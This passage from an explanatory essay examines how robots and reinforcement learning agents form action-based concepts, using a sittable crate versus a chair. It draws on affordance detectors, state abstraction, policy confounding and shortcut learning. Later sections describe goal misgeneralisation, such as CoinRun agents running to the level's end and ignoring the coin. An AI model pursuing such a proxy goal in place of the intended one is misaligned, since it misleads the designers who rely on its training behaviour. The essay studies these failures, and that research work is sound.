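The program accepts the upturned bin because the bin fits the definition, so more examples of sitting would not exclude it, just as more practice would not stop the robot from offering the crate. The program would need other information to exclude the bin, such as the object's appearance, its name or where it usually stands in a house. Hinkle and Olson expected that adding appearance would improve their program, because appearance contains information that the spheres do not.

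With 20 training examples, the program found 6 of the 22 sittable objects in the test set. With 45 it found 13, and with 85 it found 18. The number of other objects it wrongly called sittable rose from none to three and then to six. More data mostly corrected the underextension, but it also made the program more likely to label objects sittable in general. A designer who tracked only the share of sittable objects found would have missed the rise in false positives. Some of the six may have been plain mistakes rather than things a person could sit on, and a single trial is weak evidence.

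An overturned chair causes a different problem, because it is a chair but is not ready to use. The programs of 1991 and 2019 both turn the object over and test whether *any* stable position would work, which shows only whether it is a chair. In *Prepare the Chair for the Bear!*, Meng, Wu and colleagues (2023) built a robot system that also gets the chair ready. A robot arm scans an unfamiliar object on a table and turns it over to scan the hidden side, and the system then simulates sitting on the complete model. If the object is a chair, the arm sets it upright and facing the right way, and a small humanoid robot seats a teddy bear on it. An upright chair facing the wrong way counts as inaccessible, just as a chair against a wall might be.

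The arm handled 12 new objects in 45 trials and classified them correctly every time. It prepared the chair successfully in all 30 trials that involved one, and the humanoid then seated the bear in 29. The engineers had attached handles and visual tags to the objects, so the success rates are weak evidence of how well the arm would grasp furniture in an ordinary house. When Meng and colleagues skipped the second scan, the program failed to find the right upright position in 6 of the 30 trials, because it had reconstructed the seats of overturned chairs poorly. The second scan removed these errors by adding data about the object in front of the robot, not about chairs in general.

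A third group of errors comes from the sitter's body. Meng and colleagues used chairs for children up to three years old because the robots could not handle anything larger, and the bear stood in for a child, a hospital patient or an elderly person. An elderly visitor could not use a toddler's chair, even though it is a chair. Their program would not detect this problem, since it scales the simulated sitter to the size of the object. Wu and colleagues' program does the same. It might therefore accept a doll's-house chair, which they mention as something that looks like a chair but fails to work as one, unless the limits on height ruled it out. The 1991 program instead used limits based on human ergonomics, and needed a separate definition for high chairs. The designers have to specify who the seat is for, because more sittings by the same simulated body would not resolve these errors.

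The remaining errors are mistakes about the physical world, which better simulations and sensors should remove without any change to the definition. Wu and colleagues' program accepted a television stand because the simulated body leaned back on its open door, and a radio because the body leaned on the antenna. The simulation treated each object as a single rigid piece, so the door could not swing and the antenna could not bend. In one of Hinkle and Olson's rooms, the depth camera failed to measure the nearest chair because it was too reflective. The upturned bin would still count as a chair after such improvements, and a more accurate simulation might even reveal more ways to sit on it.

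### Learned affordances in 2026

Newer systems learn affordances from pictures, without building and testing a 3D model of each object. *What Objects Enable, Not What They Are* (Siva, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) presents one such system, A4D, for robots that have to plan. A4D starts from CLIP, a network that turns pictures and phrases into vectors (lists of numbers), so that the vectors for a picture and a phrase with related meanings tend to be close together.

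For each affordance, A4D takes the vector *z*₊ of a phrase that describes it, such as "movable", and the vector *z*₋ of a phrase that describes its absence. The line from *z*₋ to *z*₊ is the *affordance axis*. A4D then finds how far along this line a picture with the vector *z* lies:

λ = ⟨*z* − *z*₋, *z*₊ − *z*₋⟩ / ‖*z*₊ − *z*₋‖².

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. λ is 0 at the opposite phrase and 1 at the affordance. A4D answers yes if λ is above ½, which means the picture is closer to the affordance than to the opposite phrase.

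In a made-up example with two-number vectors, "not movable" is at (0, 0) and "movable" is at (2, 0). A picture of a cart at (1.3, 0.4) gives λ = 2.6/4 = 0.65, so the detector classes the cart as movable. A picture of a patient's walking frame at (1.3, −5) also gives 0.65, because the second number has no effect on λ, even though it may contain everything that distinguishes a walking frame from a cart. The designers of an affordance detector want it to ignore such differences, and as a result it treats the two objects alike.

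Without further training, CLIP was right only 48.1 per cent of the time on the kinds of object and affordance that A4D later trained on. Siva and colleagues therefore adjusted the network with labelled pictures, moving each picture's vector towards the correct phrase and away from the opposite one. They used eight basic affordances, including graspable, liftable, movable, openable and supportable. The table compares the adjusted network with GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, at its medium setting. "Seen" and "new" refer to A4D's training.

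| Kinds of object | Affordances | A4D | GPT-5.4 (medium) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | Seen | 94.2% | 78.9% |
| New | Seen | 86.3% | 79.4% |
| Seen | New | 60.8% | 85.4% |
| New | New | 60.5% | 82.5% |

A4D's score fell by about 8 percentage points on new kinds of object and by more than 33 on new affordances. It could apply what it had learned about "movable" to objects it had never seen, but it did not gain a general understanding of what objects are good for. GPT-5.4 shows no such drop. Its lower scores in the first two rows may be partly because it was unfamiliar with how these labels treat borderline cases, which A4D could learn from its training examples. GPT-5.4 took about 2.6 seconds for each answer, compared with 22 milliseconds for A4D, which matters for a robot that has to keep moving.

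With this pattern, a robot that has learned "sittable" could walk into an unfamiliar house and recognise most of the places to sit, which would be useful. But those places would include the crate and the coffee table, and the better the learned grouping carries over to new objects, the more objects the robot will find that are sittable but aren't chairs. The scores also combine both kinds of error, so 86.3 per cent could reflect too many objects accepted, too many rejected or some of each.

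A4D's labels cover only whether the robot could do something. In one demonstration, the instruction is to move the cart, and A4D identifies the cart as the object it labels "movable" with the highest confidence. A walking frame beside a patient's bed would also be correctly labelled "movable", and perfect accuracy on that label would give the robot no reason to leave the frame there. The instructions for labelling new affordances specify a robot's viewpoint, "not for a human". "Sittable" would therefore describe what the robot could sit on, and designers who wanted seats for guests would have to rewrite the instructions.

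### Confident answers and added affordances

A4D can also estimate how likely it is to be right. It limits λ to between 0 and 1, then uses a separate set of labelled pictures to convert it to a probability by isotonic regression. This conversion can take any shape as long as a higher λ never gives a lower probability. The user chooses a tolerance τ below 0.5, and A4D treats an answer as uncertain if the probability lies between τ and 1 − τ. With τ at 0.1, for example, a probability of 0.8 is uncertain and 0.95 is not.

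Siva and colleagues passed the uncertain cases to GPT-5.4. On new kinds of object, this raised accuracy to 93 per cent while using GPT-5.4 for fewer than a fifth of the answers. They note that the method offers no formal guarantee about its probabilities. A more serious limitation for the crate is that the probability estimates whether the affordance is present, and a person can clearly sit on a sturdy crate of the right height. A well-calibrated system should therefore be confident about the crate, so if it consulted a person only when it was uncertain, it would not ask about the crate.

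Designers could respond by adding a new axis, which for affordances takes few examples. When Siva and colleagues left one affordance out of training and then introduced it, average accuracy on it rose from about 70 per cent with no examples to over 92 per cent with 16. In ordinary use, a model that handles images and text would propose the new affordance and label the pictures. GPT-5.4 made errors in about 15 per cent of such labels, and adding errors at that rate to the training labels lowered accuracy only slightly. Scattered errors may partly cancel out, but if the labeller accepted every crate as a seat, A4D would learn the same error. The labelling instructions already favour acceptance, because they count "probably yes" as yes.

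Adding affordances can also reduce accuracy on the ones already learned. Siva and colleagues added new affordances over three rounds without reusing the old training pictures. When they used all the available examples of the new affordances, accuracy on the original ones fell from 98.5 to 57.9 per cent. Using only five examples at a time limited the loss to 13.8 percentage points, and using ten gave a better balance between learning new affordances and retaining old ones. The axes also stay fixed after training, so A4D does not correct itself when a robot tries and fails to move something.

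Mathematically, an axis does not have to represent an affordance. A designer could try one that runs from "not a seat for guests" to "a seat for guests", with photographs of crates and roped-off chairs among the labelled examples. It is unclear whether 16 pictures would be enough, since permission and original purpose are often harder to see than a flat surface. The designer would also have to retest the robot's earlier affordances after adding the axis.

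## What learning from action and reward keeps and discards

A4D ignores the differences between a walking frame and a cart because its designers built it to measure one thing at a time. An agent that learns from reward can come to ignore such differences without anyone planning it. Reinforcement learning researchers have worked out the conditions under which an agent can do this without losing reward, and a house full of objects that can bear a person's weight easily meets them.

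### When merging two situations is free

A *state abstraction* is a rule that merges situations an agent can treat as the same when choosing actions. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an agent that must reach the far end of a wide, empty hallway. Its position on a grid has two coordinates, but its position across the hall doesn't affect how soon it can reach the end. If the hall is *N* squares wide and *M* long, an agent that tracks only its distance along the hall has to distinguish *M* situations instead of *N* × *M*, and it does just as well.

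The general rule uses the action value *Q*\*(*s*, *a*), which is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts as well as possible afterwards. A rule φ that sorts states into groups belongs to this type if

φ(*s*₁) = φ(*s*₂) ⟹ *Q*\*(*s*₁, *a*) = *Q*\*(*s*₂, *a*) for every action *a*.

Under one rule, two states may share a group only if every action has the same value in both. Abel reports a proof by Li and colleagues that, under this rule, the best policy based only on a state's group gets as much reward as the best policy based on the full state.

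Suppose the household robot is standing beside an object while a guest waits. It can bring the object, which earns a reward of 1 if the guest sits down, or it can look elsewhere, which takes one more step and finds a good chair. With γ at 0.9, the action values are as follows.

| Object beside the robot | Bring it | Look elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Dining chair | 1 | 0.9 |
| Storage crate | 1 | 0.9 |
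| Crate, if the scorer deducts 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Crate, if the scorer deducts 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Cardboard box that collapses | 0 | 0.9 |

The first two rows match, so the robot can merge chairs and crates without losing reward. It can't merge either with the cardboard box. In the third row, a deduction of 0.05 makes the values differ, so the exact rule no longer allows the merger. The robot should still bring the crate, because searching further would reduce its reward by more. Only a deduction above 0.1 would change its choice.

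Trained networks seldom produce exactly equal values, so Abel also covers rules that merge states whose action values differ by up to ε. The loss is then at most 2ε*R*max/(1 − γ)², where *R*max is the largest reward. With ε at 0.05 and γ at 0.9, this limit is 10, which is as much as an agent earning 1 at every step could ever collect, so the bound guarantees nothing. The actual loss can be smaller. Merging the chair with the crate in the third row of the table would lose nothing, since the robot should bring both. With a tolerance, the rule also no longer determines a single grouping. A stool may be close enough in value to merge with either a chair or a crate, while the chair and the crate are too far apart to merge with each other.

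The definition requires states in the same group to have equal action values, but it doesn't require states with equal action values to share a group. Even a rule that puts every state in its own group satisfies it. The robot can therefore merge chairs and crates, but it doesn't have to. A network with spare capacity may keep them apart for reasons unrelated to reward, perhaps because most crates are plastic. Whether it does depends on things the definition leaves out, such as the network's size, its earlier training and how readily it learns each visible feature.

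A robot experiment shows both a distinction that an agent could drop and one that it needed. In *Learning Manipulation Skills Via Hierarchical Spatial Attention*, Gualtieri and Platt (2019) simulated a robot that put pegs on disks in a three-dimensional grid. It received a reward of 1 for each peg it placed and −1 for removing a placed peg. The robot first saw the whole grid as eight coarse cells, chose one, saw that cell in more detail and so on. With three pegs and a grid 16 cells across, this scheme cut the table of values from about 10²⁴ entries to about 10¹¹. Gualtieri and Platt proved that the scheme meets the definition above, so a standard learning method can still reach the best policy if it tries every action in every situation often enough.

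The robot did no worse when its sensor also stopped reporting placed pegs and empty space, so that a cell with a finished peg looked the same to it as an empty cell. The two differ in value, since grabbing a finished peg carries a penalty of 1, but the robot should choose neither. Telling placed pegs from unplaced ones did matter, although they are the same kind of object, so the concept the robot needed was closer to "peg worth picking up" than to "peg".

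### Symbols that come from skills

Robots that plan several steps ahead usually combine ready-made skills, such as grasping or carrying, and need some way to describe the world between one skill and the next. Konidaris (2015), in *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop*, restates a result he published with Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez in 2014 about what this description needs. They define a *symbol* as the name of a set of states, together with a test for whether a state belongs to that set. A plan works if each skill can start from every state in which the previous one might end. To check this, the agent needs a symbol for the states where each skill can start, and the symbols required to work out where each skill might end. They showed that these symbols are both necessary and sufficient for planning with those skills.

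In the simplest case, a skill ends in the same set of states wherever it began, so *n* skills need only 2*n* symbols. The program draws an arrow from one skill to another if every end state of the first is a starting state of the second, then plans by searching for a path along the arrows. After drawing the arrows, it can discard the tests that tied the symbols to the world.

Suppose the household robot has a skill called "offer a seat", which can start when the robot is holding something that will support a guest and ends with the guest sitting down. The symbol for the starting condition covers both the chair and the crate, and the planner doesn't need one that covers only chairs. It would need a narrower symbol if the robot also had a skill that worked on chairs but not on crates, such as tucking them under the dining table. But that symbol would stand for things that fit under the table,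 which is another concept defined by action.

Konidaris describes a robot that moves an apple between two boxes. It starts with five motor skills and symbols for details such as whether the gripper is in position around the apple. When one skill always follows another, the robot joins the two. After further rounds it has a single skill, moving the apple to the other box, and needs two propositions: "the apple is in box 1" and "the apple is in box 2". The word "apple" is Konidaris's label, and a pear that the gripper could hold would presumably have worked as well.

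Here, "necessary" means only that the symbols are needed to determine whether a plan can be carried out. Konidaris notes that these symbols are not enough for reasoning about expected reward, which requires probabilities. The result also allows an agent to have extra symbols. A robot could learn a symbol for "chair" from language, but it would not need that symbol to work out how to get a guest seated.

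### What affordance models leave out

*What can I do here?*, which supplied the definition of success by intent, similarly limits what an agent learns to predict about its actions. It defines an affordance as a set of state-action pairs that succeed in that sense, whatever the reward. For example, a coffee machine affords making coffee even to someone who would be better off not drinking it. The agent can then learn a *partial model*, which predicts only the results of afforded actions.

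One experiment put a simulated agent in a square box with a wall down the middle. A small network learned from random movements whether an action would move the agent left, right, up or down from a given position. A second network, the partial model, learned to predict where the agent would end up, but only from movements that the first had classed as achieving one of these moves. The researchers compared five partial models with five ordinary models, which had learned from every movement, on pushes of 0.75, larger than any in training. For a push away from the wall, all five partial models gave reasonable predictions, but only one ordinary model gave a good one. For a push into the wall, the ordinary models predicted that the agent could pass through it, while all five partial models correctly predicted that the push would achieve nothing.

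The partial models generalised better because they had less to learn. They did not have to predict what happens when an agent runs into a wall, for example. Selective models also helped most when data were scarce. In a grid world with 25 to 200 recorded paths, planning worked best with a moderate number of afforded actions, and the best number rose as the data grew. Designers who want a robot to learn quickly therefore often have reason to encourage it to discard information.

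What the agent discards depends on the intents. For example, the crate fulfils the intent "the guest is sitting down" but not "the guest is sitting on furniture made for sitting". In the 2020 experiments people wrote the intents by hand, so designers using this method can write the intended category into an intent, provided that a program can check whether the outcome satisfies it.

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to many tasks and uses a large language model to propose the affordances. It distinguishes task-agnostic intents, which depend on the robot's body and hold across tasks, from task-specific ones. A gripper can pick up a visible red block with nothing on top of it whether the task is stacking or tidying, but putting that block on a blue one is useful only for some tasks. By that distinction, getting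 a person to sit on a crate is close to task-agnostic, while choosing a proper seat for a guest is task-specific.

The test used a simulator where a robot had to move coloured blocks close together. The language model was given a written rule that a block is movable only if it is present and has nothing on top, and it listed the afforded actions. The planner explored only those actions, and the language model also predicted their results. With three blocks and a budget of four simulated look-aheads, a planner that considered every action never finished the task. The filtered planner finished in five steps on average, and a planner with a perfectly accurate list of affordances took two. With seven blocks, the filtered planner earned 0.21 and the unfiltered one −0.84. These are averages of four runs, and the spread on the 0.21 was 0.62, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain. In a separate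 test with a perfect simulation of the world, the search still failed when the affordances were wrong.

Khetarpal and colleagues also prove that an agent able to reliably complete tasks of up to *n* steps must have encoded a predictive model of the actions available to it, with a typical error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. The proof assumes that the agent can reliably reach any set of states that someone might choose as a goal. Those goals would include having a guest on a chair and not on a crate, so an agent that could reach them all would have to tell the two apart. A robot trained only to get guests seated doesn't meet this assumption, so the proof doesn't show that it would learn the distinction.

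### A thousand encounters

Suppose now that a person scores each delivery 1 for a proper seat and 0 for a crate. Evidence that distinguishes the two is then available in principle, but the robot has to come across it.

Say that one encounter in 1,000 is a distinguishing case. If encounters are independent, the chance that 1,000 of them contain none is

(1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

More than a third of robots trained this way would never see an object that could correct their concept. A robot would need about 3,000 encounters to reduce the chance of seeing none to 5 per cent. If the penalty for each mistake is 1, a robot with the wrong concept loses an average of only 0.001 per encounter.

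The designers are unlikely to notice a loss that small. If guests turn down 5 per cent of good seats for reasons of their own, the average score over 1,000 encounters will vary by chance by about 0.007 from one batch to the next, which is seven times the loss. The robot gets a clearer signal when it brings a crate, because it receives the 0 for that specific delivery. But it also gets a 0 for each of the roughly 50 good seats that guests turn down, and it has nothing to distinguish the crate's 0 from those.

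The calculation depends heavily on encounters being independent, and in houses they are not. A robot that trains in a home with a crate by the front door may see it daily, while a robot in the flat next door never sees one. The number of different objects and rooms in the training data is probably a better measure of the evidence than the number of encounters.

### Habits that hide the evidence

An agent's own behaviour can also make distinguishing cases rarer. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this *policy confounding*. In their main example, an agent in a simulated maze sees a green or purple signal at the start and must walk to the goal of the same colour at the far end. It can always see where it is, but it has to remember the signal. Once it has learned to take one route after green and another after purple, it no longer needs to remember the signal, because its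 position indicates the colour.

Suau and colleagues then put ice in the middle of the maze, so that the agent slid from one route to the other. After sliding, it could no longer choose the right goal. The agent had always been able to cross between the routes, but it stopped doing so once it had settled on its two paths.

They define the problem by comparing what the agent observes with what would happen under intervention. Let Φ(*s*) be the part of the state that the agent keeps. Its representation is confounded by the policy π if, for some state and action,

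*R*^π(Φ(*s*), *a*) ≠ *R*^π(do(Φ(*s*)), *a*),

or if the same mismatch occurs in its predictions of the next state. The left side is the reward that follows Φ(*s*) when the agent arrives there in its usual way. On the right, "do" means putting the agent there regardless of how it would normally have come. In the maze, arriving at the green goal always earns 1 under the agent's own policy. If someone simply places the agent there, the signal might have been purple, and the reward could be 1 or −1.

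Suau and colleagues compared two standard learning methods in three small mazes, with ten runs each. PPO learns only from recent experience with its current policy, whereas DQN also relearns from a store of older experience. PPO's score in the altered mazes rose at first and then fell as the agent settled into a route, so it had learned something that worked more widely and then lost it. DQN kept performing well in both the original and altered mazes. When they cut its store from 100,000 experiences to 10,000, its score in the altered maze fell too.

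Replacing one action in five with a random one stopped PPO from getting worse in the first maze. Random actions were not enough in a second maze, where the agent always picked up a key before walking to a door. In the test it started near the door without the key, a situation that random actions had rarely produced during training. Suau and colleagues built these mazes to show the effect, and they leave open how often it appears in realistic settings.

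The household robot could easily form such a habit. Early on it wanders, and one in 1,000 objects it encounters is a distinguishing case, such as a crate. Then it learns that the dining room always has a free chair and goes straight there. If 99 out of 100 trips now avoid all distinguishing cases, their rate drops to one in 100,000, and the chance of meeting none in 1,000 encounters rises from 37 to 99 per cent. The robot may even stop checking whether an object is flat and firm, since everything it finds beside the dining table is both. A locked dining-room door would then have the same effect as the ice in the maze.

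### Concepts as tools for reward

These mechanisms might belong only to simple artificial agents, or they might reflect what concepts are for in any learner. In his essay series *Concept Safety*, Kaj Sotala (2015) discussed the hypothesis that a given task and kind of data have one best organisation, which any capable learner will tend to find. If so, people and AI systems might end up with similar concepts even if they work quite differently. Sotala also developed a different idea in the series, that concepts are tools for getting rewards.

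Sotala considers an animal that must find food and avoid danger in unfamiliar circumstances. It cannot rely on fixed responses, so it learns which situations lead to reward, and it learns faster if it groups situations that offer the same reward for the same action. Suppose an action in one situation brings food, and four other situations each lead to that situation in one step. Sotala expects the animal to form one concept for those four, and to treat that concept as closer to the food situation than to situations many steps away.

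Sotala's main example is a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score, and matched or beat human players on 29 of 49. Its developers published a map of how its network represented moments in Space Invaders, coloured by the value the program assigned to each. Moments of similar value were often close together even when they looked different, and some that looked alike were far apart because their values differed. Sotala interpreted this as a primitive space of concepts organised by value.

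The map partly supports him. It shows a representation from late in the network, just before the program calculates its action values, where one would expect value to matter most. Earlier layers may be organised by appearance. Each point on the map is a whole screen, so the map cannot show whether the program has a concept of a ship or a shield. For the robot, the closest parallel would be a map that places "next to a crate" and "next to a chair" side by side, but a network could produce such a map and still separate the two elsewhere.

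If concepts serve rewards, a new option can force people to redraw a concept. Sotala's example is land ownership. Before aircraft, nobody had to decide whether owning a field included the air far above it. When flight forced the decision, he guesses, people reasoned from things they already valued. A plane that flies high enough doesn't harm the landowner, and asking permission from every owner along a route would make flying impossible. People with other priorities would have drawn the line elsewhere, and some landowners no doubt cared more about controlling everything above their land. By contrast, little changes when children discover that a glass's volume is separate from its height, because few of their values depend on the difference.

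Sotala hoped that an AI system could do the same, reclassifying its old concepts in whatever way earned the most reward under its original reward function. Researchers now study the wider problem as concept extrapolation. Sotala's proposal works better in the landowners' case than in the robot's. People deciding about aircraft could weigh convenience, privacy and the cost of enforcement, but a robot rewarded only when guests are seated would be guided by the same reward that led it to count the crate as a seat.

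### When the robot gains a skill

A change in skills can enlarge an action-defined concept without any further training on the concept itself. Let *K* be the robot's set of skills, and let

*A*ₖ = {*x* in *X* : some sequence of skills from *K*, applied to *x*, ends with a guest seated}.

If the robot gains a skill and loses none, every sequence that worked before still works, so *A*ₖ can only grow or stay the same. Relatedly, Konidaris writes that new high-level skills must result in a new representation.

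In the 200-object example, the robot accepted the 80 things a guest could sit on as they stood, 50 of which belonged to the intended category. Suppose an update teaches it to unfold things and turn them over. The engineers who made the update may not have considered its effect on what the robot accepts as a seat. The ten folded or upturned chairs become usable, and recall rises from 83.3 to 100 per cent. But perhaps 15 of the other 110 objects are bins, buckets and drawers that can hold a person when turned upside down. The robot now accepts 105 objects, 60 of which belong to the intended category, and precision drops from 62.5 to 57.1 per cent.

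This applies most directly to robots that plan with their skills, because a planner works out anew what it can achieve with each object. A single network that has learned to fetch particular kinds of object would not start fetching bins just because the robot had learned to turn them over, though it might after more practice under the old reward. Either way, the designers would have to repeat any earlier test of which objects the robot treats as seats, even if the reward and training pictures had not changed.

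### Whether the data have a natural organisation

Replying to Sotala, Jacob Cannell defended the hypothesis of one best organisation, arguing that any combination of data, computing limits and optimisation criteria has a single optimal solution, apart from different ways of encoding it. Finding the exact optimum is impractical for any interesting problem, but he thought that learners would become more alike as they approached it. As evidence, he noted that an early visual area of the brain breaks images down with filters that respond to edges at particular angles, and that artificial networks trained on natural images learn similar filters in their first layer.

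Sotala answered that people and machines would share concepts only if two further assumptions held. The same organisation must be optimal for both cells and digital computers, and the brain must have evolved to come close to it. He found the second assumption plausible for combining sight with touch but doubtful for abstract mathematics. Another commenter, torekp, asked whether anyone knew the brain's optimisation criteria, and how much the optimal solution would change under different criteria.

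That question matters most for the robot. People buy chairs, arrange them, talk about them and notice when a guest looks embarrassed, while the robot's reward depends only on whether someone sat down. By Cannell's own account, different criteria may have different best solutions. Edge filters are weak evidence against this, because almost any task involving a photograph benefits from finding edges, whereas few tasks depend on separating furniture from storage.

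The alignment researcher John Wentworth has since developed a more physical version, the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. The idea is roughly that most of the detail in a physical system has no effect on things far away from it, and the small amount of information that does makes a natural summary. Wentworth expects a wide variety of minds to learn the same summaries, and human concepts to be largely made of them. This gives some reason to expect that a capable robot will have something like "chair" available. Chairs share a cluster of features, such as legs, backs and a place at a table, and a robot that knows some of these can predict the others.

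But "firm, flat and knee-high" is a natural summary too, since it predicts what will happen when someone sits down. A robot might learn both summaries, and the hypothesis would not predict which one its policy relied on. The hypothesis applies even less well to permission, because the rule against sitting on an heirloom chair may exist only in the owner's head.

Learning without reward is a stronger reason to doubt that the robot discards the difference between crates and chairs. Sotala acknowledged that people build models of their surroundings automatically and form some concepts out of curiosity. An artificial network that has to predict the next camera image needs to represent crates and chairs differently because they look different. A vision-language-action model probably distinguishes them before the robot earns any reward, and later training may leave that distinction intact.

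The robot can still act as though it were absent. The agents in the maze could remember the signal, and they coped better with unfamiliar routes early in training than they did later. Once they had settled on a route, remembering the signal no longer earned them more reward, although nothing in the reward required them to forget it. A robot that keeps learning on the job could lose the difference between crates and chairs in the same way.

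## Predicting which feature an agent will generalise by

When crates and chairs earn the same reward, the reward doesn't determine which concept the robot will learn, but the trained robot will still act on one. If designers could predict which one, they could change the training plan before the robot carried a crate to anyone. Experiments in simple games have identified some of the factors that determine which concept an agent learns, and in one kind of maze researchers can now predict an agent's choices fairly well from its training.

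### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how agents perform on levels they have never seen. The agent starts at the far left and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so the supply is practically unlimited.

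Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin beside the wall at the right-hand end. When they then moved the coin to random places within reach, the agents still dodged enemies and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. During training, getting the coin and going right had required the same moves. The coin and the right-hand end were *confounded features*, meaning that they always occurred together in training, so the agents could not learn from the reward which one mattered.

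An agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident, so its raw success rate can be misleading. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the altered levels, while a program that moved and jumped rightwards at random got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive. Langosco and colleagues made the same comparison with an invisible coin as the baseline. Their agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than the invisible one, so seeing the coin may have influenced them slightly.

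Since the coin had always been next to a wall, the agent could also have learned to go to the wall. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there. The agent also had a component called the critic, which estimated the value of each situation during training. The critic gave its highest values just to the left of the wall, and its estimates hardly changed when the coin was present. Anyone forecasting the agent's behaviour from the critic would have wrongly expected it to stop at the wall.

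### Why the skills survived and the goal did not

The levels varied in layout, enemies and obstacles, so the agent could not rely on a memorised series of moves and had to learn to jump and dodge in general. The coin was always in the same position, so an agent that ignored it lost nothing. A household robot's training could be uneven in the same way. Training in a thousand homes with different stairs, rugs and doorways would make it very good at fetching, but it would learn nothing about crates if none of those homes had a crate in the way.

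Langosco and colleagues list two conditions for goal misgeneralisation. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some other goal must match the intended one in training but diverge from it later. They consider these conditions necessary but not sufficient, because the agent must also learn the other goal rather than the intended one. They expect this when the other goal uses simpler features or brings more frequent success. In one of their mazes, an agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. When they reversed the ratio, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were now useless.

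A few exceptions in training can prevent this. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agents then collected coins anywhere. But in another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, where the reward was cheese near the upper right corner, agents kept heading for the corner unless training had placed the cheese across quite a large region.

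In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured how common the exceptions must be for an agent to learn the right goal. They call a level distinguishing, much like a distinguishing case here, if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still fall short on the right one. Under ordinary training, agents in two of the three environments learned the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10 per cent of training. In the third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1 per cent was enough. They also proved that, with returns scaled from 0 to 1, an agent pursuing the wrong goal everywhere can still come within ε of the best possible score if distinguishing levels make up no more than ε of training. This shows that an agent could learn the wrong goal, but not that it is likely to. The crate that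 appeared once in 1,000 encounters was rarer than either threshold, but there is no reason to expect the threshold to be the same in a house as in a maze.

### Features that are easy to extract

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties of a feature. Its *predictivity* is how reliably it indicates the right answer in training, and its *availability* is how easily the network can extract it from the input. They built artificial datasets with two features, one more predictive and the other more available, and measured how far networks over-relied on the more available one. Networks can therefore use a less predictive feature because it is easier to extract.

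A robot can probably detect a flat top at knee height very easily from its camera images. It has to infer "made for sitting" from legs, a back, upholstery and the object's place in the room, and a few seats have none of these. If crates are rare in training, the flat top is also almost as predictive as the intended category. For both reasons, designers should expect the robot to generalise by the flat top.

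The two properties are related in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability in trained networks and found that it rose with the correlation between the shortcut and the right answer. However, in Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird, the measure could not detect a shortcut that the network learned after another one. A designer who removed the robot's reliance on flat tops might therefore find that it had also been relying on chair legs.

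### Colour, shape and chance

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether an agent would generalise by colour or by shape. They trained it to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials, excluding those where the line blocked its way, so it seemed to have generalised by colour.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the environment and found that the apparent preference for colour over shape came largely from an arbitrary choice. An agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow appears in both the red and green grids, so an agent can find a yellow line using either one. An agent that relies on the green grid can easily detect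 the yellow gem but has trouble detecting a red line, so it tends to choose the gem. This explanation is incomplete, because an agent's choice between red and green lines explained only 56 per cent of the variation in its choices between the gem and the red line.

The choice of grid could depend on the random seed, the number that sets the network's starting weights and the order of the training levels. On black backgrounds, about as many agents preferred red lines to green ones as preferred green to red, although their training differed only in the seed. In another batch of 512 agents, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still finding its way well. If one run in 500 produces such an agent, 100 runs have only about an 18 per cent chance of including one.

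The original images had another problem that a person looking at the full-sized game would not have guessed. The program shrank each picture before the agent received it, which made the line invisible about half the time but the gem invisible only about a fifth of the time.

### 108 agents, two features each

In 2026, researchers studied such choices more systematically and also varied the order of training. Each of their mazes was an 8-by-8 grid with random walls and one rewarded object of fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. The training objects came in three colours and four shapes. The researchers trained 108 agents, some on one object and others on one object and then a second. They trained another 190 with an unrewarded object also in the maze, for a total of 298.

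For testing, they added one new colour and two new shapes, giving 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Every agent faced every pair for 100 episodes. In each episode it could reach one object, reach the other or run out of time. From these results the researchers calculated an Elo score for each object, as chess federations do for players. The chance that an agent picks *A* over *B* is

*P*(*A* over *B*) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*V*ₐ − *V*ᵦ)/400)),

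where *V*ₐ and *V*ᵦ are the two scores. A lead of 200 points corresponds to a 76 per cent chance. The score for reaching nothing is fixed at zero, so an object with a negative score is one that the agent usually leaves alone.

To test whether a single list of scores could describe an agent, scores were calculated from three-quarters of the pairs and used to predict the rest. Excluding near ties, they correctly predicted the more frequent choice 89.7 per cent of the time, which means the agents' choices were mostly consistent. The scores come from watching the trained agent, so they cannot yet forecast its choices before training.

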